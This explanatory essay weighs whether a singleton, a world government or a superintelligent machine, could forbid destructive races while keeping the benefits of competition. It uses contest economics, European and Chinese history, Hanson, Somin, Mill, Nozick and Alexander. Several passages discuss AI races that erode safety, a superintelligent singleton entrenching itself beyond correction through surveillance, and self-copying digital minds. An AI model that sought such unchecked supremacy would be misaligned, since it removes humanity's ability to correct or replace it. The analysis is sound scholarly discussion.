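# Whether a singleton can keep the benefits of competition while forbidding destructive races

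## What a singleton is and what competition does

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a world government or a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than people at nearly everything. The idea appeals to some people who think about the long-term future because a singleton could stop arms races and other rivalry that leaves everyone worse off. Critics reply that it would also stop the rivalry that drives innovation, variety and the correction of errors. Defenders think it could run markets, experiments and contests within limits it sets. The disagreement depends on what competition does and how much of that a singleton could reproduce.

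In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In his definition, the agency at the top can prevent threats to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

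Very different arrangements could count as a singleton. Bostrom lists a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. He also uses the word "agency" very broadly. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together count as a singleton. So would a moral code that required its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people followed such a code and could check who else did, the holdouts would gain by joining, so it could spread to everyone without a government behind it. A universal code could rule out war, but it is harder to see how people could use one to run a competition, such as one for research grants. A republic or a machine could more easily act as an overseer, the authority that sets the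 rules of a competition and can change its outcome.

According to Bostrom, all these forms share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which every party would like all of them to hold back but none will do so alone. Two states may both prefer fewer missiles, but with no authority above them, each has to rely on the other's word. A singleton could hold both to an agreement. Bostrom's examples include arms races, a rush to colonise space that uses up the resources found there, and evolutionary pressure towards ways of life that nobody would want. A singleton might still solve these problems badly, and Bostrom allows that it could be good, bad or neutral.

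### What a race costs

Economists measure the waste in a race with a model that Gordon Tullock devised to study rent-seeking, the pursuit of privileges such as a monopoly licence. Two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. A rival that spends x when its opponent spends y has an expected net gain of 100x/(x + y) − x. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives its best reply, x = 10√y − y.

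Suppose one rival starts by spending 1. The other's best reply is to spend 9. The best reply to 9 is 21, and the best reply to 21 is just under 25. The escalation stops when both spend 25, because the best reply to 25 is 25. Each rival then has the same even chance as if both had spent 1, but together they have spent 50, half the prize. The loss grows with the number of rivals. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the general result that each of n identical rivals chasing a prize worth V spends (n − 1)V/n². Ten rivals therefore spend 9 each and 90 in total, leaving each with an expected gain of 1.

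This is the plainest case of a destructive race, a rivalry in which each party's effort mainly cancels the others' or harms third parties, so that all would gain if someone limited it. Capping spending at 5 would keep the two rivals' odds even and raise each one's expected gain from 25 to 45. Neither rival can secure this gain by limiting only its own spending, because if one spends 5, the other does best by spending about 17.

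The type of limit matters, though. Corchón shows that if one of two rivals values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as the other, the first does better in an open contest than in a coin toss. Cutting both sides' spending by the same proportion would keep the odds the same and benefit both, but an overseer would have to know what each side was going to spend. The model also assumes that rivals calculate well. In May 2026, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* reported finding no published comparison of how AI systems and people spend in such contests.

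### When the spending makes something, and when it does damage

Chung (1996), in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, models a contest whose prize grows with the rivals' total spending, as when research by every firm adds to what the winner can sell. In Chung's worked example, scaled up by a hundred, total spending of z creates a prize of 20√z. The rivals as a group would do best to spend 100, which creates a prize of 200 and leaves a surplus of 100. Two competing rivals spend 225 in total and keep a surplus of 75, while ten spend 361 and keep 19. Useful effort reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it, because each rival still gains by improving its own odds at the others' expense. Chung also finds that the group may spend too little when extra spending does little for a rival's odds.

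Those sums count only the rivals' gains and losses, not any benefit to the public. If every unit spent in the contest for the fixed prize of 100 also yields research worth 1.5 to the public, the two rivals' combined spending of 50 produces 75 of public benefit, and an overseer that capped their spending would make the world poorer. Corchón makes the same distinction for policy, arguing that a planner concerned with social welfare would stop many wasteful contests, such as fights over monopoly rights, and might subsidise many productive ones, such as research and development.

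Stopping the wrong contest also does harm. *Crowding-out in productive and redistributive rent-seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2007) models rivals who decide whether to enter a contest that requires a minimum outlay. When effort pays off steeply, the rivals would spend more than the prize was worth if they all entered, so each sometimes stays out, and occasionally nobody enters. Society loses nothing if the contest would only have redistributed existing wealth. But if the prize still had to be discovered, it stays undiscovered, which the paper calls the "lost treasure" effect. A ban on a productive race would cause that loss every time.

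Harm to bystanders has the opposite effect. Suppose each unit of spending does 0.8 units of damage to people outside the contest. The rivals' incentives don't change, so each still spends 25, and outsiders lose 40 on top of the 50 that the rivals waste. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes such a race, in which states that put enormous value on reaching superintelligence first would probably leave less time to make such systems safe, divert money and effort from safety research, and find it harder to cooperate on that research. The pressure varies, however, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all alter the outcome.

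*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race like this. Paired participants chose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants chose Unsafe about as often under the 90 per cent ceiling as under the 60 per cent one, and their appetite for risk in a separate task did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had, and also when they were behind, though the statistical support for the effect of being behind is weaker. These two findings come from exploratory analysis, done after the data failed to support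 the preregistered hypotheses. In this game the players bore the risk themselves, and it would be surprising if people took more care when strangers bore it.

### Futures that nobody chose

Competition can also set the course of a civilisation. *Will humanity choose its future?* (Assadi, 2023) uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people. Over thousands of years of fighting for territory, the larger groups tended to win, and hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

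The same process could go further. Assadi imagines digital minds that copy and modify themselves under competitive pressure, keeping whatever makes them better workers and dropping the rest, possibly including consciousness. In space, settlers who spent resources on anything besides further settlement might slowly lose ground to those who spent everything on it.

A world government could prevent this by banning practices that bring an advantage but that people do not want. Assadi gives two alternatives to such a singleton. The first is strong coordination among many parties. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited their own licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, with no outside authority to police them. The second is a strong advantage for defence, which would let a community ignore its competitors and live as it liked. Assadi argues that if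 an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three remedies fail, its probability is at least the chance that they all fail. If each had an even chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, that chance would be one in eight.

An evolutionary future is not bad by definition, and competition alone does not make a future evolutionary. Assadi does not count rivalry that someone set up deliberately for a purpose, as when a society has businesses compete for customers. That exception leaves room for the bounded competition that defenders of a singleton have in mind, in which an overseer permits and protects rivalry within limits it enforces.

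### Five jobs

Keeping the benefits of competition is a vague aim, because competition serves several functions and can serve one without the others. In the worked contest, for example, the two rivals drive each other to great effort but accomplish nothing else. Vickers (1995), in *Concepts of Competition*, distinguishes the incentives that competition creates inside organisations, the selection of more efficient organisations over less efficient ones, and innovation. For a singleton, it helps to distinguish five functions: generating variety, selecting among results, motivating effort, revealing dispersed information, and giving people somewhere else to go.

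Variety comes from people who disagree and back their own ideas. It depends on exploration, which means trying an option that currently looks worse to learn whether it is better. An overseer could order ten attempts at a problem, but it might well order ten that it already found promising. A monopolist also has a weaker incentive to innovate because a new product displaces profits it already earns, which is known as the replacement effect. Rivalry does not guarantee variety either. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives an equilibrium formula under which a third rival who valued the prize at 40 would spend nothing against two who each valued it at 100.

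Selection requires failures to stop as well as successes to spread. In a market, a firm that keeps losing money runs out of it and stops without anyone ordering it to. A wealthy overseer can always pay for a failing project to continue another year. A project has a soft budget constraint if it expects such a rescue and a hard one if it doesn't.

Motivating effort looks like the easiest function of competition for a singleton to take over. It can hold a tournament, in which rewards depend on rank among the entrants rather than on absolute results. It can also use yardstick competition, which judges each unit by comparison with similar units, whether or not they share a market. Both methods require participants who are trying to beat each other. Economists have doubts about whether even ordinary firms do this under common ownership, where the same owner holds stakes in rivals.

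The information that competition produces is harder for a singleton to replace. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002, translated from a 1968 lecture) treats competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. On that view, an overseer cannot work out the result in advance and skip the contest. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt 2013) separates Hayek's claim that markets use knowledge scattered across society from his claim that competition to innovate creates new knowledge. Good enough surveillance might let a singleton collect what people already know, but it would still need trials to discover what nobody knows yet.

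Exit is the ability of people or resources to leave one community, firm or jurisdiction for another. Bostrom points out that when a state ruins its economy, some of its people may emigrate. In a singleton, people could still move between regions or employers, but they could not leave the jurisdiction of the highest authority. Contestability is the degree to which a newcomer can displace whoever holds a position. In a singleton, challengers might likewise displace firms and governors every year but have no way to compete for the highest position.

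So an overseer might manage some of these jobs and not others, and success at one is weak evidence about the rest. The question is whether one authority can forbid destructive races and still get all five benefits from the rivalry it allows. It would have to tell destructive races from other rivalry, and then leave the permitted rivalry alone even when it disliked the results. Economists who study large firms call the second requirement selective intervention: a central authority promises to leave its units alone except where stepping in brings a net gain. A head office that breaks this promise may lose staff to a competitor, a risk a singleton would not face because it has no competitors.

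## Why critics say that ending outside rivalry slows progress

Critics think that a singleton with no outside rival to overtake it could get steadily worse at solving problems without anyone noticing. The economist Robin Hanson makes a more general argument in *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that some systems tend to innovate and grow with time, and others tend to decay and die. The biosphere as a whole has accumulated innovations and spread into new environments, while each organism declines after an early period of growth. Industries supplied by many different firms keep improving, but the firms themselves slow down. Hanson says software, legal codes and empires also tend to decay, and he fears that a world government would too.

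The post treats rot as one drawback to weigh against the benefits of larger government, such as freer trade and an end to wars between states. It also suggests that rivalry can fade before a world government exists. Policy-makers everywhere already follow similar policies on medicine, finance, aviation and nuclear power, and hesitate to depart far from them.

### How well the analogies hold

The mechanism is clearest in software. Programmers add features and adapt to new hardware haphazardly, so parts that were once separate come to depend on one another. Each change then forces others, until starting again is easier than continuing to patch. A program with 100 parts has 4,950 possible links between pairs. If its designers sort the parts into ten blocks of ten and allow only one link between each pair of blocks, the maximum falls to 495. Laws become entangled in a similar way, and Hanson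 cites the emperor Justinian's simplification of Roman law as an attempt to untangle them. But Justinian was reforming his own empire's code, and companies rewrite their own software, so repair need not always come from outside. Hanson leaves open whether keeping global institutions simple and modular would be enough.

The comparison with organisms is weaker. Biologists usually explain ageing by noting that natural selection does little to preserve a body once it has passed on its genes, and governments have no obvious equivalent. Firms are a doubtful case too. If they aged as bodies do, old firms would fail more often than young ones, but Hanson acknowledges that a firm's chance of failing does not seem to depend on its age. The evidence for rot in firms is that older ones grow more slowly, but a firm that already serves most of its market will grow slowly however well its managers run it.

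Empires are a better warning because they have risen and fallen throughout history. Hanson later added a 2023 study of premodern states as evidence that such states decay with time. When an empire fell, however, other states took over its land and people. A singleton can by definition prevent threats to its supremacy, so it might decay without falling. In another post on world government, Hanson warns that a government with no outside threats could more easily preserve itself even if it did harm. Hanson nevertheless expects the first attempt at world government to promise too much, inspire little loyalty and end with people vowing never to try again, but a government that people could get rid of that way would not have been a singleton.

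Nuclear power is the closest analogy to bounded competition. Hanson blames strict regulation for large increases in its cost, and argues that intrusive, globally coordinated rules can hold back a whole industry, much as domination by a few firms can. The rules exist to prevent accidents, so higher costs alone do not show that regulators made a mistake. But if every country adopts the same rule, nobody can see what a different rule would have done.

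Earth's biosphere and the world economy have no outside rivals, yet they keep improving because their parts compete and nobody is in a position to stop them. This complicates the critics' argument, because the absence of outside rivals can't be what makes a system decline. But a singleton would add an authority that could end internal competition, perhaps to protect a favoured project or avoid disruption, and there would be no outside rival to take advantage of the mistake.

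### Why better government might not help

In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that the weakness of past governments was useful. Because rulers could not manage most areas of life, communities and states competed, and this competition drove cultural evolution. A more capable government could let a society function with much less competition. Its culture might then drift, as customs changed in ways that weakened the society and no rival exposed the damage.

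Hanson invented futarchy, a system that could bring this about. Voters choose the goals, and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. If it works as Hanson hopes, governments and firms would grow, perhaps until there was a world government. While many governments remained, those with sensible goals would do much better than before, and those with harmful goals would decline faster. Hanson expects this wider spread of results to help in the long run, after a transition that might be painful.

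Under a world government, everything would depend on one choice of goals, so outcomes would not vary as they do among rivals. *Beware Competent World Govt* describes a futarchy that aims to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging, yet let its culture drift until humanity shrank "comfortably toward extinction". With a long-term goal that ruled out collapse, the same system might spread civilisation to other stars.

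Hanson offers this as a plausible account and does not measure how much past competition improved cultures. He also uses "adaptive" in the biological sense, which does not mean good. The early farmers Assadi describes had an adaptive culture, but it made them sicker. Hanson wants to keep much the same selection process that Assadi fears could lead to a future nobody would choose, so anyone who shares that fear has a reason to want part of that process stopped. This objection does not answer the worry about error, which is that a government sure of its goals and good at reaching them may never learn that they were wrong.

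### What neighbours do for a failing country

Bostrom, who thinks that a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, concedes to critics that a bad one would lack the outside protections that states now have against their own failures. If a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, science and technology may spread to it from elsewhere, and better-run societies may inspire reform or revolution. Bostrom also accepts that surveillance and mind control might make a bad singleton permanent. A good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within its borders to reduce the danger, but a bad one would have little reason to.

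Ilya Somin, a legal scholar writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that governments compete for investment, trade and productive workers, which rewards effective policies and discourages excessive taxes. A country that finds a better policy can get ahead, as Britain did in the nineteenth century, the United States in the twentieth and the fast-growing Asian economies more recently. Other countries can then learn from it. The example of the West helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe, and the move to democracy in Spain and Portugal probably encouraged Latin American countries to follow in the 1980s and 1990s.

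Somin also thinks that people choose more carefully when they move than when they vote. One ballot almost never changes an election's result, so most voters have little reason to study what a government does. A family that moves gets the government it picked, so it has good reason to learn about that government first.

The essay concedes that a federal constitution might protect regional differences, though Somin notes that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time, with crises giving them the opportunity. It also concedes that a world government might remove the barriers that now stop people from crossing borders. The second concession is important because someone who cannot get a visa today benefits little from the existence of better-run countries. That person might have more choice among the regions of a world state with open internal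 borders, though only on matters the regions were still free to decide.

Somin's tax example shows how hard it can be to tell useful competition from a destructive race. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, proposed a 15 per cent minimum tax on multinational firms. Somin objects that it would suppress valuable competition between governments. A supporter could answer that governments undercut one another to attract the same firms, and all end up with less money for public services. Who is right depends partly on how well governments would spend the money. A singleton would have to decide for everyone, and might leave no low-tax country for comparison.

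A mistake at that level could also last a long time. Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance each year of turning into a dictatorship. The chance of that happening within a century is 63 per cent, not the 37 per cent Somin gives, which is the chance that it stays democratic. The correction makes the argument stronger, although the 1 per cent is only an illustration.

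Somin doubts that the world needs to take such a risk, because a few major powers can solve many global problems by agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 greatly reduced emissions of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world government. But countries gained no military advantage by continuing to use those chemicals, so the treaty's success is weak evidence that states could stop an arms race in the same way.

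### Experiments in living

Someone has to try a policy before others can copy it, and a world state would have no neighbours to try it first. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) made the classic case for letting people experiment. Mill argued that because human beings are fallible, it is useful to have different "experiments in living" as well as different opinions, and that people can only find out what a way of life is worth by living it. He expected few of these experiments to improve on established practice, but thought that human life would stagnate without the people who made them.

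Mill's argument does not require many sovereign states. He allowed society to restrain people who harm others, and the pressure he most feared was that of custom and public opinion, which can be as strong in a small country as in an empire. A singleton could protect people from that pressure. But Mill wanted people to be free to try ways of life that they themselves thought worth trying. If they first had to persuade an overseer that a way of life was promising, few would try anything the overseer thought foolish.

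Computer scientists have a related reason for wanting many independent attempts. A program that looks for the best design by making small changes and keeping each improvement will often stop at a design that no small change can improve, even though a very different one would be much better. The usual remedy is to restart the search from many random points. If each start has a 5 per cent chance of leading to the best design, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of fifty independent starts will find it, compared with 5 per cent for fifty copies of the same start.

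Some critics conclude that a civilisation needs competing agents and some randomness, as ecosystems and economies do, and should not run like a machine under one control. Even perfectly rational minds could disagree and compete, because they would need the same information to agree, and no physical system could give every mind everything that all the others know. But a single decision-maker can also choose to use randomness, as a person running a computer search does. The argument therefore supports independent attempts, which a central authority might allow, more than it supports independent states.

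In *On Liberty*, Mill attributes Europe's progress to the variety of paths that its people and nations had taken, and cites China as a warning that uniformity can hold back a talented people. Historians and economists still argue about that comparison.

### Divided Europe and unified China

In *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment* (2017), the economic historian Joel Mokyr explains how Europe's political division could have helped new ideas survive. Between 1500 and 1700, many authorities wanted to defend ancient learning against its critics but could not coordinate across borders. The Jesuits, he writes, would have loved to suppress Copernican astronomy but could not impose their will north of the Alps. Scholars in trouble at home published or moved abroad. After the Church banned Galileo's work, smugglers took it out of Italy, and printers in Strasbourg and Leiden published it.

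Rulers also competed for talent. In 1666 Louis XIV of France and the king of Poland both offered lucrative posts to Vincenzo Viviani, a mathematician who had studied under Galileo. The Grand Duke of Tuscany responded by making Viviani court mathematician. A single emperor might have paid him just as well, but would not have had to match a rival's offer.

The historian Walter Scheidel applies the argument to institutions in *Escape from Rome* (2019). *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, Koyama's 2021 review of the book, explains the reasoning. After the Roman Empire fell in the west, no empire reunited Europe. Europe's weak rulers had to bargain with nobles, cities and the Church, and this bargaining produced parliaments and other institutions that eventually made states stronger. China did reunify, and its emperors faced fewer independent powers. In the early fifteenth century the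 Ming court sent fleets on long voyages at enormous expense, then stopped when opinion at court changed. Scheidel regards this as "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making". In Europe, competition between states gave each a reason to keep sending ships.

Perhaps something else made Europe both divided and inventive. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) examines why Europe stayed divided. Its computer model splits the world into hexagonal cells and runs from 1000 BCE, when each cell is an independent state, to 1500 CE. Neighbouring states fight, with odds that depend on how productive their land is and on obstacles such as mountains and seas, and the winners absorb the losers. To measure unity, the economists squared each state's share of a region's cells and added the squares, so one state holding everything scores 1 and five equal states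 score 0.2. Over 30 runs, China came close to 1 by 1500, while Europe was at about 0.2.

They then removed the obstacles from the map, and Europe still unified later than China. Making all land equally productive while keeping the obstacles changed almost nothing. The two regions unified at a similar pace only when both changes were made together. China had a large, fertile plain from which one state could conquer the rest, while Europe's good land lay in several separate areas. This makes it less likely that inventiveness or prosperity caused Europe's division. But the model leaves out economic growth, so it can't show that division caused growth. Geography could also have helped Europe in other ways, for instance by making trade easier.

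Division alone was clearly not enough. In a column for VoxEU, a site where economists present research, Mokyr points out that India and the Middle East were divided for much of their history, and Africa even more so, without a comparable burst of growth. Koyama, who finds Scheidel's case fairly persuasive, says nobody yet knows how much division mattered compared with other causes.

Comparing periods within China avoids some of the problems of comparing China with Europe. China was a single state for only 1,142 of the 2,132 years between its first unification in 221 BCE and 1911, according to Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues. Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, and his colleagues turned Joseph Needham's 27-volume history of Chinese science into a database. In an interview with ChinaTalk, *Autocracy and Stagnation*, Huang reports that inventions per head peaked while China was divided,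 between the fall of the Han dynasty in 220 and reunification under the Sui in the sixth century.

This evidence helps the critics, but it has weaknesses. *Lessons of History*, Stanford's summary of Huang's 2023 lecture, dates the peak era of Chinese invention from the fourth century BCE to the sixth century CE, but China was a unified empire for more than 400 of those years. Counting inventions per head also favours periods with fewer people. If a population doubles and its inventions rise by half, the rate per head falls by a quarter, yet everyone has more inventions to use.

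The Song dynasty (960–1279) is the hardest case for the critics. Huang dates gunpowder, printing and the compass to this period. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2017), in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, estimate that China led the world in living standards under the Northern Song, the first part of the dynasty, but had fallen behind Italy by 1300. Huang admits that the Song challenges the thesis, but says that the earlier, divided period was still more inventive when important inventions are given more weight. The Song also had powerful rival states on its northern borders, and Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues count the years from 1127, when it had lost northern China, as a period of division. The Song shows that a large, centralised state could innovate, but no Chinese empire was ever a singleton.

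Europe's division did it great harm. Mokyr describes wars that devastated prosperous regions, among them the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, and armies that spread disease. Constant fighting also improved European weapons and military organisation, and Europeans used that advantage to conquer and enslave people on other continents, so the race harmed third parties on a vast scale. Unity did not reliably bring peace, however. Koyama notes that although wars were more common in Europe, the most devastating premodern wars took place in China.

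In VoxEU, Mokyr reports a rough consensus that the European system did more good than harm in the very long run. That judgement concerns wars fought with muskets and cannon, which Europe could survive. It would be rash to extend it to rivals armed with nuclear weapons, or with the future weapons that Bostrom fears could cause extinction.

Mokyr also thinks that Europe needed intellectual unity. Scholars across the continent shared Latin, a classical education and membership of the "Republic of Letters", an informal network that judged new work and gave credit to whoever published first. A book took as much work to write for one duchy as for all Europe, so authors would have had less reason to write if their audience had been small. Europe's intellectuals had one large market with common rules, and many rulers who might protect them. A singleton could easily supply the market and the rules,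 but the protection would be harder to replace, because it depended on printers and patrons beyond the reach of the authority a writer had offended.

Other scholars explain Europe's growth with less emphasis on rivalry between states. *Two Paths to Prosperity*, which Mokyr wrote with Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini, contrasts cooperation through clans in China with cooperation through guilds, universities and self-governing towns in Europe. Hoffman's *Why Europe?* (2026) traces growth to the history, religion and intellectual heritage of north-western Europe and to its distance from the Eurasian steppe. These accounts overlap with Scheidel's, which also emphasises the steppe, because the threat of mounted raiders encouraged Chinese rulers to centralise. But they make it harder to tell how much of Europe's growth came from rivalry.

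### Would a singleton have the faults of an empire?

Bostrom replies that a singleton need not behave like the governments in these examples. He thinks some singletons would be rigid, inefficient, unimaginative and prone to expanding their own powers, as people expect of large bureaucracies, but others would not. A superintelligent machine might guarantee security and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. It might also use evolutionary algorithms, which vary candidate solutions and keep the better ones, to increase the diversity within its borders.

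The historical evidence is considerably weaker when applied to a machine that nobody could overthrow. China's emperors relied on an examination system that, in Huang's account, gave officials similar training and beliefs and left few independent centres of power. The emperors, like many rulers who blocked innovation elsewhere, had reason to fear people with other ideas. The machine might have no such fear and no need for officials who thought alike. It could also keep its laws simple, if complicated rules are what make governments decay.

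The reply is weaker against Hanson's later argument, in which the world government is efficient and imaginative but does harm because it pursues the wrong goal. It also doesn't answer Mill, who argued for experiments because the people in charge may be mistaken, however well they run things. Bostrom's machine would increase diversity if that helped it achieve its goals, so an experiment that might show those goals to be wrong would need some other protection.

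## How defenders say one authority could host competition within limits

Defenders of a singleton think it could contain nearly as much competition as the world does now. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democracy, where many people and groups pursue their own aims under one government. Rival newspapers, churches and supermarkets, for example, already compete while sharing a police force.

Bostrom uses the phrase "internal ecology" for the different societies that a good singleton might keep within its borders. These societies could do for a failing region much of what neighbours now do for a failing state. They could not invade to remove a terrible regional government, but the singleton could remove it.

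In evolutionary algorithms, Bostrom's other suggestion, the population of candidate designs tends to fill up with near-copies of whichever did well early on, and then the search stalls. One common remedy is the island model, in which programmers split the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange a few members. A world of partly separate societies might stay varied for the same reason. But the programmer also writes the rule that scores the designs, so the search only improves what the programmer chose to measure.

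### Changing which traits succeed

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) explains how a singleton might steer competition without ending it. His worry, close to Assadi's, is that minds with no interest in play, art or friendship could outcompete minds that value them. He doubts that anyone could keep the first kind from appearing without banning experiment and self-improvement, which would create a "fossilized world". A singleton could instead tax the first kind and subsidise the second, changing the conditions under which each thrives. A tax would also cost less than a ban, because people would still use the efficient, joyless methods where these brought the greatest returns.

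Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One does nothing but work, and its wealth grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other takes time off and its wealth grows by 3 per cent. After a century the second group holds about 13 per cent of the total. If a government moves one percentage point of growth from the workers to the others each year, both grow by 4 per cent and their shares stay equal.

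A neighbouring country that contained only workers and had no such tax would still grow by 5 per cent. If the two countries began at the same size, the neighbour would be 2.6 times as large as the taxed country after a century. Bostrom therefore thinks that only a singleton could keep such a policy going. A country that adopted it alone might give it up early if it foresaw that it would fall behind. The tax would also slow a singleton's growth, but nobody could take advantage of that.

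Bostrom doesn't want the singleton to favour one way of life everywhere. Many agents with no inner life might be harmless or useful, as other species are to people, and the singleton would only need to restrain those that left less room for everyone else. It could let new things develop, then intervene if they turned out badly.

Waiting for evidence of harm works best when the harm builds up slowly. Bostrom expects that digital minds could copy themselves, doubling their numbers in days or less. At one doubling a day, a thousand copies would become about a million in ten days. An overseer would then have to decide what to forbid before seeing much evidence.

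### Many communities under one guarantor

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines life in such a world. A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one community, social justice activists another, and people who want to lose weight a third, where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the staff room. Each community writes its own charter and picks its own form of government, even absolute monarchy.

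A united government, which Alexander calls UniGov, sits above all the communities. Every community contributes to its army, whose only job at first is to stop invasions. UniGov then takes on harms that cross borders, such as carbon emissions that threaten other islands. It also stops communities from broadcasting to people who have chosen not to listen. Most importantly, it guarantees that anyone who wants to leave can get a free ticket out at a UniGov embassy, and it will destroy a city that tries to prevent this.

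The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar proposal forty years earlier in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick asks readers to imagine that anyone can create a world and fill it with whomever they like, but that everyone in it can leave and create their own. A world lasts only if nobody in it would rather move to another, which limits how badly people can treat one another. If a potter adds 30 to what a village produces and the village gives the potter only 20, another village would gain by offering 25, and a third by offering 28, until the offers approach 30. People who add little to what others produce would get much less protection from this bidding.

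Nozick thought people were too different, and societies too complicated, for anyone to design the best community in advance. He preferred to let people try many communities, abandon or change the ones they disliked, and copy the ones that worked. His approach is a good answer to the worry that an overseer would permit only promising experiments. In Archipelago, a group that wants its own island has to find enough members, but it doesn't have to persuade UniGov that its way of life is good.

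Nozick wanted the central authority to be a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else. Alexander thinks libertarians, conservatives and liberals could all like Archipelago, since libertarians could have their free market and conservatives could have a town where everyone goes to the same church.

### Children, the cost of leaving and a growing remit

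Children are born on islands that their parents chose. Nozick saw that this is a problem, because children need to learn what alternatives exist, and their parents' community may exist to keep some of those alternatives out of sight. Alexander proposes strict laws on child-rearing and a compulsory class, taught by a UniGov representative, about the other communities and how to reach them. The class limits the control that UniGov promises each community over what it hears from outside.

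*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, asks who would control the army, choose the teachers and write the curriculum, questions Alexander never answers. It also points out that islanders pay taxes to a government in which they seem to have no vote. Over the course of Alexander's description, UniGov's role grows from stopping invasions to regulating pollution, broadcasts and schooling, and taxing people who leave a high-tax community after using its services. Each addition solves a real problem with the previous version, so it is hard to say where a well-meaning UniGov would stop.

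Leaving also brings losses that a free ticket doesn't cover. If Nozick's potter would lose friends, customers and property worth 10 by moving, the village can go on paying 20 without losing the potter. The LessWrong reply adds that people may put up with a community because it makes goods they need. Alexander doubts that exit would discipline governments much in practice. Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few do so for political reasons, and hardly any who threaten to move to Canada do so.

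The right to leave a community also does not guarantee entry to another. Alexander lets communities turn newcomers away, and only UniGov's capital has to accept everyone. Someone whom no other island will accept could move only to the capital, so how much mistreatment that person put up with at home would depend on how well UniGov ran the capital.

Commenters on LessWrong defended Archipelago as a way to judge small changes, such as whether a region should have more control over its own affairs. Alexander uses it similarly, and calls it impractical as a plan because the world has no empty frontier. The objections still matter for a singleton, which might be able to create new places to live but would have to answer the questions about schools, armies and votes.

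### The argument from ordinary law

States have stopped some kinds of rivalry while others flourished under their rule. In 1495 the Emperor Maximilian I and the estates of the Holy Roman Empire outlawed the feud, which nobles had treated as a lawful way to settle disputes, and set up a court to hear their quarrels instead. Enforcement took decades. Historians estimate from court and coroners' records that the homicide rate in western Europe fell by more than 90% between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century. Trade grew enormously over the same period. A merchant who no longer has to pay for armed guards can spend the money on stock, and can compete with rivals who might once have robbed him.

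Laws against fraud can create markets. The economist George Akerlof explained why in 1970, using the example of used cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are good and half are bad. Buyers value a good car at 100 and a bad one at 40, and owners would accept 80 for a good car and 20 for a bad one. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, 70, so owners of good cars refuse to sell and only bad cars change hands. If a court punishes sellers who lie about a car's condition, buyers will pay for good cars again, and each sale leaves buyer and seller better off by 20 in total.

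Alexander extends the argument from theft and violence to the struggle for control of the government. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that a ruler strong enough to crush anyone who started a fight would spare everyone the harm of fighting. Alexander replies that people then compete to control the ruler, so that Catholics ban Protestantism where they might once have killed Protestants. A liberal state forbids such bans as well. One strong authority can then protect variety that a struggle for power would destroy, because each group can live as it likes without having to defeat the others.

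The historical record supports this argument only in part. Medieval merchants kept a good deal of order without a state by refusing to trade with known cheats. Governments that put down robbers also sold monopolies to their friends, and the English Parliament passed a law against most monopolies in 1624. These states had neighbours, too, so a ruler who plundered traders might lose them to another state.

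Courts also have an easier task than a singleton would. A robbery does harm even if only one person commits it, so a court can judge the act by itself. A destructive race may consist entirely of acts that would be harmless or useful alone, such as hiring another engineer or building another factory. UniGov would face the same difficulty with an island whose people chose to work eighty hours a week and sold everything more cheaply than the others could. Its neighbours might reasonably consider this harmful, while its customers might welcome the lower prices.

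### Telling a race from useful rivalry in advance

Duplicated effort can be worth paying for even when it looks wasteful. Suppose a vaccine is worth 100 to the public and each attempt to develop it costs 10. If each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success, a second independent attempt raises the overall chance to 84 per cent, which adds 24 in expected value for a cost of 10. If each attempt has a 95 per cent chance, the second adds less than 5 and isn't worth making. An overseer would need to know the odds to decide whether to stop the second team, and the best way to learn them is often to let both teams try.

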